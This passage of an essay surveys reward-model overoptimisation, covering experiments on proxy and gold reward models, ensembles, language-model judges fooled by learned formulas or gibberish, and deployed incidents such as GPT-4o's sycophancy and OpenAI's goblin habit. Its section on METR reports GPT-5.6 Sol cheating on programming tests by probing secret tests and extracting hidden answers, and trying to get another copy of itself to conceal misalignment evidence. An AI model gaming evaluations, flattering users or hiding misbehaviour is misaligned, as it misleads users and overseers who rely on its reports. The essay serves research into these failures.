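Docking scores, which a program computes by fitting a molecule into a model of a protein, are so easy to exploit that chemists advise against optimising them alone. When *Directly Optimizing for Synthesizability in Generative Molecular Design using Retrosynthesis Models* (2024) optimised only a docking score, the best-scoring molecules were greasy and carbon-rich, a type that tends to bind to many proteins and dissolve badly. The paper calls them "not meaningful" and then combines the docking score with a program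 that plans how to make each molecule. The docking score was not learned from examples, but a search can exploit its errors in the same way as those of a learned score.

### Predictors that mark down unfamiliar designs

VICE corrects a classifier after the robot has visited a false positive. A designer who has only a fixed set of old measurements can't do this, because no new result will arrive to expose the mistake. Trabucco and colleagues proposed a way to make the correction in advance, in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2021). While the predictor is still learning, a program runs gradient ascent on its scores to see which designs a search would choose. Training then lowers the scores of those designs relative to the designs in the data. Written out, it minimises

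average squared error on the data + α × (average score of the designs found − average score of the designs in the data)

where α sets how cautious the predictor should be. If the bent-wire formula had learned this way, the search would have started from ordinary paperclips and added bends, and training would have lowered the scores of the results until extra bends no longer paid. No label would have been necessary to show that a tangle is a bad paperclip. The method assumes only that a high score far from the data is more likely to be an error than a discovery.

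That assumption is a drawback because people usually run such searches to find something better than their existing designs. Setting α too high lowers the scores of real improvements along with the mistaken scores, and setting it too low doesn't correct the mistakes enough. Qian and colleagues proved that some searches need accurate scores only at the points they visit, which supports the general approach because a conservative predictor concentrates its corrections along the path of the search. But Trabucco and colleagues aim to prevent overestimates only near the data, so a search that takes longer steps than the one used in training may still reach designs whose scores were never lowered.

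## Experiments with reward models for language models

In these experiments, the learned concept is a good answer, and the recogniser is the reward model that developers use in RLHF. Text is easier to produce than molecules or robot movements, so researchers can track both the reward model's score and a separate measure of quality through a very long search.

### Learning from comparisons

Few people could say whether an answer deserves six or seven out of ten, but most can say which of two answers they prefer. Developers therefore collect comparisons. A person reads a prompt with two answers and picks one, and the reward model learns to predict the choice. It is usually a language model altered to produce a single number in place of the next word. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, set out the usual rule, which takes its name from the statisticians Bradley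 and Terry:

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

If A scores 2 points more than B, the model predicts that the person will pick A 88% of the time. Training adjusts the constants to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Only the differences between scores for the same prompt matter, because adding 10 to the score of every answer leaves the probabilities unchanged. A reward model can therefore learn that one answer is better than another without learning whether either is good.

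These approximations are much less accurate than the 99.99% paperclip classifier. Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models of three sizes, which matched people's choices in 66% to 71% of held-out comparisons of summaries and 67% to 69% of comparisons of chat answers. Part of the shortfall is unavoidable because people disagree with each other. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) puts the typical agreement between human annotators at 60% to 75%.

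### Two ways to raise the score

In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N answers to a prompt and a program returns the one with the highest score. The language model doesn't change. Researchers calculate the KL divergence from ordinary sampling as log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 5.9 nats for 1,000 answers and only 10 nats for 60,000.

Reinforcement learning changes the language model. The model writes some answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones slightly more likely. Each round starts where the last one ended, so the model can move much further from its starting point than with best-of-N. Some of Coste and colleagues' runs moved more than 150 nats, and matching that with best-of-N would take more than 10⁶⁵ candidates.

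### A large model in place of people

To find out when the score starts to mislead, researchers need to know the true value at every stage of optimisation, which would mean repeatedly asking people to judge thousands of new answers. To avoid this expense, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a "gold" reward model, which had 6 billion parameters (adjustable constants) and had itself learned from human judgements. They used it to choose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these choices and kept the rest for testing. These smaller models served as proxies. The researchers optimised a language model's answers against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model. Because the gold model's score counted as the true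 value, any gap between the two scores was an error of the proxy.

In both methods the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Researchers call the falling stage overoptimisation. With *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed these curves:

best-of-N: gold = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold = d × (α − β × log d)

The constant α describes the initial improvement, and β describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. Under best-of-N, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). If the curves continue, the score returns to its starting level at four times the divergence of the peak under best-of-N, and at about 7.4 times under reinforcement learning. The researchers chose the best-of-N curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000, which is better evidence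 for the curve than if they had fitted it afterwards.

Larger proxies did better. Under reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for all of them, but β shrank steadily as they grew. More data also helped, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons a proxy of any size did little better than chance. The two sizes of language model that Gao and colleagues trained, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, reached their peak gold scores at almost the same divergence and had about the same gap between proxy and gold. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. Reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-N for the same gain, so divergence is a poor measure for comparing the two methods.

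The fall in the gold score rules out the mildest explanation, that the proxy's errors are independent of quality and normally distributed. With such errors, the gold score would keep rising, as it does in the theorems on U = V + X. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to extremal Goodhart. Their example is a proxy that always treats greater length as an improvement, as the bent-wire formula did with bends.

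Gao and colleagues also calculated the effect of collecting fresh comparisons and training a new reward model at *k* evenly spaced points during optimisation. If α and β stay the same, the final gold score rises by β × d × log k. They did not test this procedure, which resembles the repeated retraining that kept Fu and colleagues' robots away from false positives.

The models in this work belong to the GPT-3 generation, but the formula for the reinforcement learning curve also fits some newer methods, which train a language model directly on comparisons and have no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found this fit using GPT-4's judgments as the gold reward. Correcting for length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

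### How many comparisons a better answer takes

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. The greatest gain in gold reward is roughly proportional to

√(min{log M, K})

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget, the largest divergence that the developer allows.

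The formula comes from a simple model of choosing an answer. Each possible answer has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a fraction *p* of all answers suit any given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. They contain no information about any other answer, so a policy can do no better than find the best of those 2pM. The highest of *n* normal draws is, on average, at most σ√(2 log n) above the mean. The KL budget sets a separate limit of σ√(2K), by the same calculation that earlier gave 112.5 nats for a rise of 15 standard deviations. Put together, and with a small correction, these limits give

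gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Aouad and colleagues also proved that a developer can come close to this ceiling. If the M comparisons cover every pair among about √(2M) answers, they rank all of those answers, and the policy can choose the highest-ranked one that suits the prompt. The logarithm of √M is half that of M, so this method achieves about 71% of the ceiling when the KL budget and M are both large. Random mistakes in the labels don't change the form of the result.

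Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, a reward model with 70 billion parameters, supplied the gold reward. A smaller language model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts taken from real conversations. The researchers paired these answers, which gave 300 comparisons per prompt, or 300,000 in total. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. For each proxy, they looked for the number of candidates, up to 8,192, at which best-of-N gave the highest gold score.

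When K is large enough for data to be the limit, doubling √(log M) requires quadrupling log M, which means raising M to its fourth power. A developer with 1,000 comparisons would need 10¹², and one with 300,000 would need about 8 × 10²¹, or roughly a trillion from every person on Earth. The KL budget would also have to quadruple. Doubling the data from 150,000 comparisons to 300,000 adds only about 3% to the gain.

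The measurements are stronger evidence that the gain grows slowly with M than that doubling it takes the fourth power of M. For the smallest proxy with error-free labels, a curve based on √(log M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, compared with 80.3% for one based on √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. But a curve based on log M accounted for 99.0%, and it fitted slightly better than √(log M) when the researchers made a third of the labels disagree with the gold ranking. If the gain were proportional to log M, doubling it would take only the square of M, so the developer with 1,000 comparisons would need a million. For the two larger proxies with error-free labels, statistical tests favoured √(log M), though the difference in fit was still small.

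The fitted curves also include an added constant, whereas the fourth-power rule assumes strict proportionality. No run came near a doubling under that rule, because √(log M) grew by only 40% over the whole experiment even though M grew 500-fold. The experiment increased M by adding prompts, always with 300 comparisons each, so the results don't show the effect of more comparisons on the same prompts.

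Like Marklund and colleagues' first theorem, the model assumes that the values of different answers are independent. Real reward models generalise from one answer to another, so the ceiling may not apply to them. The curve fits anyway, which is interesting, but several mechanisms could produce slow growth.

The theory implies that gold reward levels off, rather than falls, as the KL budget grows. Its ideal proxy gives each answer its expected gold reward given the comparisons, which is Smith and Winkler's Bayesian correction done perfectly. With such a proxy, raising the KL budget past the limit set by the data neither helps nor hurts. A trained network can do worse because it may be confident about answers for which the comparisons provide no evidence. Aouad and colleagues therefore advise letting K grow in step with log M.

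### Asking several reward models

If a reward model's errors come partly from chance, a developer might train several models and distrust any answer on which they disagree. Coste and colleagues tried this with ensembles of five reward models, using a gold model with 7 billion parameters. They compared three ways of combining the scores: the average, the lowest of the five, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. They also ran the experiment with a quarter of the labels reversed to imitate human inconsistency.

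Best-of-N with up to 12,500 candidates showed no overoptimisation when it used the lowest score or the disagreement penalty. The plain average still led to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy. With noisy labels, the ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 75% over a single reward model. Under reinforcement learning, the two cautious methods reduced overoptimisation but needed a small KL penalty to prevent it. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as large, which noticeably lowered the quality of the answers.

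Eisenstein and colleagues got a less encouraging result with real human comparisons. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models by fine-tuning each of five separately pretrained language models five times. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large amount of text. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons, but two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 candidates was best. The comparisons had therefore left much of the models' behaviour undetermined, as the photographs had for D'Amour and colleagues' classifiers.

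Ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs were the most useful. With the largest reward models, best-of-N summaries beat ordinary ones 90% of the time using such an ensemble, 87.3% using an ensemble whose members shared a pretraining run, and 85.3% using a single reward model. The members of Coste and colleagues' ensembles also shared a pretraining run, but those ensembles appeared to work better, perhaps because a gold model rather than people provided the labels.

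Some errors survived in every ensemble. About 8% of the chat answers in the human data contained lists, and people liked them no better than other answers, but after reinforcement learning about half of the answers contained lists. Summaries doubled in length, but when the reward was for factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers, which avoided getting them wrong. All five members of the ensemble rewarded these changes, so there was no disagreement to penalise.

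*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains the limit by splitting each reward model's error into a part shared by all the models and a part specific to that model. Averaging reduces the specific part but not the shared part, and disagreement between models reflects only the specific part. If both parts have a variance of 1, the error variance is 2 for a single model, 1.2 for an average of five, and still slightly more than 1 for an average of a thousand. Adding models therefore does not stop a strong enough search from exploiting the shared part.

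*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) used school mathematics problems with known answers, so the true value could be measured without a gold model. The language model learned from the verdicts of several evaluators. Its accuracy improved at first, but late in training it fell while the combined reward continued to rise, as had also happened with one evaluator.

### Judges that explain themselves

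Developers now often ask a language model to mark answers, sometimes after writing out its reasoning. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this reasoning makes the judge safer to optimise against. Their gold judge, a large open model called gpt-oss-120b, marked answers from 0 to 9, and smaller judges learned to reproduce its marks. Some of the smaller judges gave a mark immediately, while others first wrote out reasoning, which they had learned to do from the gold judge's reasoning.

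On a fixed set of answers, the immediate and reasoning judges differed only modestly in how well they agreed with the gold judge. Language models trained against the immediate judges showed the familiar pattern of rising marks from the judge and falling gold marks, but those trained against the reasoning judges earned very high gold marks. This result is a clear exception to the weak evidence Gao and colleagues had found that reward models with equal test error are equally robust to optimisation.

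The language models that earned high gold marks had learned a formula that misled the judges, including the gold judge. The researchers found this by reading the answers, since the gold score alone would have indicated success. The formula also worked on GPT-4.1, which marks a widely used public test. On that test, a model with only 8 billion parameters beat Gemini 2.0 Flash at creative writing about 90% of the time.

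Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, found meaningless text that leading reward models scored above reference answers written by GPT-5. Like the fooling images, this text came from a search designed to find it, so the result doesn't show that ordinary training would produce it.

### Decline or collapse

In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), Wang, Tian and colleagues observe that in such failures the language model tends to learn to look good to the evaluator, and rarely collapses completely. The longer summaries and extra lists fit this pattern, as does the gradual decline from a peak in the gold-model curves. But collapses do occur. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), training against a judge with 72 billion parameters reduced a language model's answers to almost nothing, and the judge continued to reward them.

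An experiment with legal questions produced a similar collapse without a learned judge. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained the language model Qwen3-8B with a hand-written score that counted citations, legal jargon and words but did not reward correctness. On 320 yes-or-no questions, the proportion of correct answers fell from 50% to 7.2%, mainly because the model stopped answering. It gave a properly marked "yes" or "no" 90% of the time before training and 10.9% afterwards. Its responses also became wordier and more lawyerly.

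Sahoo and Shenk prove, under simplifying assumptions, that never answering is an optimal response to a score that doesn't penalise silence. However, their model may have failed to answer because it ran out of room. The program cut every response off at 256 tokens, but the score rewarded length well beyond that point. Responses grew until they reached the limit, and the verdict was supposed to come at the end. The researchers can't tell whether this was the cause or the model learned to abstain, but a rerun with a higher limit would help to decide. When the model did answer, it was right 65.7% of the time, up from 55.6%, but this is based on only about 35 answers.

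This failure comes from an omitted value rather than a wrong boundary. It closely fits Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, with the 256 tokens as the shared resource. People's choices give a learned reward model at least some evidence about correctness, which may be why its failures are usually milder.

### What a gold model leaves out

A gold model is also a learned recogniser with its own boundary. When its score falls late in a search, the answers may have got worse, or they may have become so unlike its training examples that the score no longer means much. When its score rises, the language model may be exploiting an error that the proxy and gold models share, as happened to Liu and colleagues. The curves measure how far the two models' scores diverge, and human judgement affects them only through the data used to train the gold model.

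When a proxy and its evaluator share errors, the proxy tends to look better than it is. Eisenstein and colleagues checked their results with two evaluators, a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons as the proxies and a general language model not trained on those comparisons. They found more overoptimisation with the language model. Gao and colleagues likewise warn that correlations between reward models may prevent their results from applying to people.

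Reversing a quarter of the labels at random doesn't make a gold model judge as people do either. Random mistakes largely cancel out as comparisons accumulate, but if most people favour a confident tone over a correct answer, the proxy learns that preference more thoroughly from further comparisons. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design captures the gap between the proxy and the labels, but not the gap between the labels and what people want. A proxy that perfectly reproduced the choices of easily impressed judges would show no overoptimisation in this kind of experiment.

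## Observations of deployed systems

Researchers who run experiments on optimisation usually decide beforehand what will count as a failure, but companies that release AI systems to the public sometimes find failures that nobody was looking for. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has published accounts of two such failures, and in both it traced the unwanted behaviour to the rewards it had used in training.

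### An update that flattered its users

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the language model that ChatGPT ran on at the time. The company hoped the update would make the model's default personality more intuitive and effective, but the new version flattered people. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this sycophancy, the tendency to affirm what a user says or implies even against the facts or sound judgement. OpenAI clearly did not intend this, because its published rules for its models explicitly discourage sycophancy.

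OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, each with its own weight, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI does not describe how it built this signal, but it was presumably a learned prediction of what users would approve of, because during training a model writes new answers that no user has rated.

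The update combined this signal with other changes, including better use of what ChatGPT remembered about each user. Every change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Individually harmless changes can add up, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 1 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has 20% of the weight, the honest answer wins by 0.90 to 0.66. At 40% it still wins, by 0.80 to 0.72, but at 60% the flattering answer wins by 0.78 to 0.70. Three changes that each moved 20% of the total weight to the thumbs signal would therefore reverse the ranking, even though any one of them alone would not.

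*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows more generally, through theorems, that optimisation increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the high-scoring answers the model already gives. This resembles the explanation of why a robot came to open the wrong drawer more often. Across a range of models and datasets, the size of this imbalance predicted whether sycophancy would rise or fall. The paper did not examine OpenAI's own signals, so it offers only a likely mechanism for the April update.

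OpenAI's standard tests of the update generally looked good before release, and so did an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new version. But OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences and usage, so the trial relied partly on the same kind of approval that training had just optimised. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at the time and released the update because users seemed to like it.

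The rollout finished on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday the company could see something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that accompany every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

The thumbs signal may have predicted approval very accurately. But a thumbs-up records only that somebody liked an answer, and OpenAI wanted answers that would serve people well. The company later said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. Predicting thumbs more accurately would not have corrected this, because the fault was in the labels, as it was when a robot hand in front of a camera fooled the people judging it.

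### Goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that in November 2025, after the release of the GPT-5.1 model, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI looked into its verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had come across "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for those words to be included. The use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the release, and "gremlin" by 52%. The words appeared in metaphors, where a single "little goblin" could be charming, and OpenAI was not especially alarmed.

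The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that the mentions of goblins were concentrated in responses using "Nerdy", one of several personalities users could choose for ChatGPT. Nerdy accounted for only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, so goblins were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the rest. This was partly because the Nerdy system prompt told the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world.

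OpenAI then used Codex, its programming agent, to compare the rewards for answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins with the rewards for other answers to the same training task. The reward for the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to answers that mentioned the creatures in 76.2% of the datasets. The company had wanted a playful style and had unknowingly rewarded one way of sounding playful. It does not say whether the scorer had learned from labelled examples of nerdiness or was a general language model following written instructions. But nobody can write a formula for playfulness, so the scorer almost certainly relied on some learned concept.

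The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet during training, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt. OpenAI thinks the habit transferred to responses without the prompt, and that later training could have reinforced it. Developers often reuse a model's answers as examples for further training, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples it had used for GPT-5.5. That model never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had.

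OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, so for Codex the company added an instruction not to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". As Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* recounts, the public discovered this instruction before OpenAI had explained it. (The words "or other creatures" guard against the nearest unblocked strategy, which here might have been elves.)

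OpenAI's account does not explain why responses that mentioned goblins received a higher reward. A commenter on thezvi, a newsletter about AI, suggested in a self-described "just-so story" that language models often settle on fantasy themes, and that goblins are playful, familiar and free of the darker associations of demons and witches. If that is right, the models already tended to mention goblins and the reward strengthened that tendency.

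### Are the goblins paperclips?

*The goblins are the paperclips*, an essay posted on LessWrong in May 2026, calls the episode the cleanest evidence available for the mechanism behind the paperclip story. In its account, a system with a narrow goal (here, the Nerdy reward) finds an unintended shortcut (the creature metaphor), training reinforces the shortcut, and the behaviour persists in situations the goal was never meant to cover.

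The essay uses this to answer a common objection to paperclip scenarios, illustrated with a column by the economist Joshua Gans. According to the objection, a machine whose goal is to make paperclips would have to improve itself to gain enough power. It would then face a control problem of its own, because a more powerful successor might override it, so it would have reason not to improve itself. The essay replies that a training process with a flawed reward was enough to spread the goblins, without any agent making strategic decisions. It accepts that Gans's argument is reasonable on its own terms and that the catastrophe in Bostrom's version would also require other conditions, such as autonomous goals and a drive to acquire resources.

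Those missing elements limit what the comparison can prove. In the steel example, the search continued until no usable paperclips were left, whereas GPT-5.5 still answered questions and wrote programs, though it occasionally mentioned goblins. OpenAI's figures show that creature words tended to raise the score, but not that the highest-scoring answers were bad. They therefore support the first part of the claim about learned concepts, that a rule can give credit for an accidental feature, and they show that optimisation made that feature more common. They do not show a strong search replacing good results with worthless ones, which happened late in some of the controlled experiments with reward models.

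The goblins' spread to other personalities also differs from maximising a learned concept. The Nerdy reward applied only in the Nerdy setting, so goblins elsewhere earned nothing from it. They look more like the CoinRun agent's habit of running to the right even after the coin had moved. Such habits can be harmful, but a more accurate Nerdy reward would prevent this one only if it also removed the goblins from the Nerdy answers.

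The essay also describes the fix as asking the model nicely not to do it. This is true of the stopgap for GPT-5.5 in Codex, but the essay leaves out OpenAI's changes to the reward and the training data.

### Cheating on written tests

A system can also exploit a measure that wasn't learned. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and published its report in June. METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 programming tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

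METR says a model is cheating when it improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests, and on another it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had tested using the same software. The model's estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated the attempts in which it cheated.

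| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tests. The usual method, which counts detected cheating as failure, gives an estimate that is too low if the model could have solved the task honestly, and too high if METR missed some of the cheating and counted those runs as successes.

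A program that compares a model's output with a stored answer may separate right answers from wrong ones correctly, because a copied answer is still right. Its flaw is an omitted value, since it does not check how the model got the answer. More examples of right and wrong answers would not fix this, but properly hiding the source code would. A survey by Wang and colleagues separates the two kinds of failure. It classes sycophancy as feature-level exploitation, in which a system exaggerates a surface trait that tends to earn a high score. It classes rewriting tests and tampering with tools or logs as environment-level exploitation, in which a system bypasses the task. This kind of cheating is good evidence that a capable agent can find ways to score highly that its testers did not intend, but it reveals little about how learned concepts fail.

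METR's definition of cheating takes judgement to apply, so a developer who wanted to penalise cheating throughout training would probably use a network to make that judgement. This would reintroduce a learned concept, and the agent would then have an incentive to find cheating that the network classifies as honest work.

### The limits of incident evidence

The OpenAI episodes were more realistic than experiments, and the stakes were higher. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users when OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update, which had passed the checks the company relied on. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models optimised for people's well-being, describes reports of conversations in which frightened or uncertain users drifted into delusion while the assistant kept affirming their interpretation. Not all of these reports concern the April update, and they cannot establish how many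 of the users would have become deluded anyway.

No gold reward exists for such conversations, and users disagree about the value of a flattering answer. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined what people wrote about ChatGPT's sycophancy. One user blamed it for leaving them deeply and wrongly convinced that a project would succeed. But about 10% of the discussions expressed positive feelings, and one person, writing as a mental health professional, defended the affirming style. Some readers were also delighted by the goblins, which raises the same difficulty in a milder form.

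It is also hard to tell what caused the sycophancy. OpenAI changed several things in the April update, and it has not published a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the thumbs signal. Some of the sycophancy may come from pretraining. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier researchers found it in pretrained models, although a later check did not find it in OpenAI's.

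The goblin investigation was more careful, because OpenAI compared answers to the same task. Even so, an answer that mentions a goblin may also be more playful in other ways, and those may have affected the reward instead. OpenAI could test this by replacing "goblin" with a duller word and rescoring the answer. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) likewise advises comparing suspected tics with writing for a similar purpose and audience.

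Researchers have begun to build controlled versions of the episode. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) gave a small language model 10,000 ordinary requests, told it to be a nerdy mentor who always mentions goblins, and kept only the answers that did so. One of these responded to a question about the time in Perth with the ancient wisdom of the goblins. Researchers can then train other models on these answers and compare a model before and after training to see where the habit spreads. However, this method directly trains models to mention goblins, so it can't show how a reward for playfulness came to favour them.

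Published incidents are also not a fair sample. People report what strikes them as funny or alarming, and the company involved decides how much to explain. OpenAI wrote both accounts of its own mistakes. It also had the right to review METR's report before publication, although METR states that the review did not change the report's conclusions. We can't use these cases to calculate how often learned rewards go wrong, because nobody has counted the rewards that worked or the failures that went unnoticed.

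### Repairable errors or visible ones

OpenAI removed the flattering version of GPT-4o within five days of beginning its release. The goblin problem took months to resolve, but the company found the reward responsible and withdrew it. These cases reasonably support the optimistic view that people tend to notice errors in a learned reward before they do great damage, and can then fix them with ordinary engineering. Users and employees noticed both problems without special tools. The repairs were also easy because neither model could stop OpenAI from replacing it, which might not be true of a very capable agent with its own goal.

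A pessimist can point out that goblins are unusually easy to notice, because a simple text search finds them. *The goblins are the paperclips* makes this point and predicts that most such errors will be subtler, such as a change in how often an agent uses a tool or how confident it sounds. The public record could look the same whether OpenAI's models had only two conspicuous faults or also had fifty subtle ones. According to the essay, hidden cases are probably much more common than famous ones, but it has no count of them. A researcher interviewed by Northeastern Global News (2026) also expected more faults to slip through, because a company may train a model for months before discovering an unwanted habit.

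There is some evidence that closer investigation uncovers more errors. OpenAI first found goblins and gremlins, then raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. The evidence on sycophancy is stronger. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* cites a 2025 comparison of 11 language models, which found that in 48% of cases they affirmed whichever side of a moral conflict the user took. The same research found that preference datasets reward this behaviour. The April update therefore looks like an extreme form of a common tendency, and withdrawing it would not have removed the milder form. None of this shows that the undiscovered errors are dangerous, and some may be harmless.

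METR faced a similar question about GPT-5.6 Sol, which had cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly. This partly reassured METR, because a company that detects and reports such behaviour would probably detect worse behaviour too. But in some of the incidents OpenAI shared, the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR might therefore become more worried if future models misbehave much less, because those models might only have learned to avoid detection. METR believes that tests before release cannot settle the question, and that outsiders would need deep access to a company's internal systems.

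## Proposals for keeping the search near the examples

OpenAI repaired its rewards after the unwanted behaviour had reached the public. This approach works as long as people can notice a fault and replace the faulty system. Several researchers have looked for protection that works in advance. They accept that a learned boundary will be wrong somewhere, and try to keep the agent among cases where the boundary is probably right.

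### The narrowest simple rule

Training normally looks for a simple rule that separates the examples from the counterexamples. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* proposes that the rule should also accept as little as possible. In the number game, a learner would prefer "all odd numbers between 3 and 19" to "all odd numbers". The learner still needs to prefer simple rules, because the narrowest rule accepts only the examples themselves. A burrito machine with that rule could only copy its five model burritos atom by atom.

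Readers of the article asked whether this just meant a classifier that strongly avoids false positives, and one wrote out a formula that penalises them about 100 times as heavily as false negatives. That would not have fixed the bent-wire formula, which had no false positives among its examples and would still have scored thirty bends above three. The penalty has to cover cases that nobody has labelled. Suppose a learner receives a small penalty for every number of bends from 0 to 100 that its rule accepts. "Three bends or more" receives 98 penalties and "exactly three" receives one, so the learner chooses the second rule and rejects the tangle without needing an example of one.

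Even a very narrow rule would accept poisoned burritos that look safe if it applied only to photographs. The proposal on Arbital is therefore to draw the boundary around the causes of the sensory data, meaning the actual burritos in front of the camera. The proposal then depends on how well the AI's model of the world represents those causes, which is also the difficulty with the diamond maximizer.

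Arbital applies the same idea to plans. A conservative planner asked for a burrito buys ingredients and cooks them, the usual way to make one, rather than designing a nanomachine to assemble it. If its goal is smiles, it might accept only smiles on people who feel pleasure, and produce them with heroin because heroin already exists. Arbital describes this as closer to the intended goal than molecular smiley faces, but not a solution. When an unusual step looks worthwhile, the planner can flag it for a person to check.

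A strong search would also test the definition of "conservative" for loopholes. Arbital suggests treating a candidate as exceptional if it is the only one inside the narrow boundary with some special property that the search was selecting for. But everything an AI plans has at least one special property, namely that the AI planned it.

No published system appears to draw such a boundary around causes. The closest tested methods are VICE and conservative objective models, which both lower the scores of things a search finds away from the examples. One of Arbital's readers thought that adversarial training might produce conservative boundaries by itself. The recognisable pictures from robust classifiers give this some support, but in Reznik and colleagues' 2026 experiment, the boundaries of robust classifiers still differed from people's.

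### Who judges the burrito

In a comment on Arbital's proposal, Paul Christiano (2016) doubted that the burrito problem needed a special kind of concept. He suggested that the AI keep a range of hypotheses about what "burrito" means and make the thing most likely to be a burrito, rather than the most burrito-like thing. Yudkowsky wasn't sure that this would be conservative. If some of the counterexamples were stale, the AI might raise the probability that its product was a burrito by making it fresher than any burrito that anyone has eaten. A hypothesis that burritos can be too fresh would prevent this, but the AI might not have thought of one. The AI might also find a weird object whose appearance made people suddenly certain that it was a burrito.

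In another comment three days later, Christiano (2016) distinguished two things the proposal might assume. The designers might hope the AI will extend "burrito" to new cases as they intended, and he felt "hopeless" about that. Or they might define a burrito as whatever some judge would accept, given enough time, and hope only that the AI makes no mistakes about the judge. On the second assumption, he saw little need for work on conservative concepts. If "definitely a burrito" is easy to learn, an AI rewarded by the judge can learn it and make things that fit it.

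Yudkowsky asked whether generalising cautiously from sample burritos wasn't much simpler than defining a judge who could detect every poison. The AI would also have to be unable to seize the judge's controls or use a poison unknown to the judge's builders. Christiano replied that the key question was how powerful the judge had to be. He found the task much less frightening if the judge had to be only modestly more powerful than the burrito maker, because it would need to examine only about 1% of the burritos. It could then spend 50 times as much effort on each one as the maker did while increasing the total effort by only about half. He thought a modest advantage would probably be enough but wasn't certain, and he called finding a winning strategy for the judge the biggest open problem in his approach.

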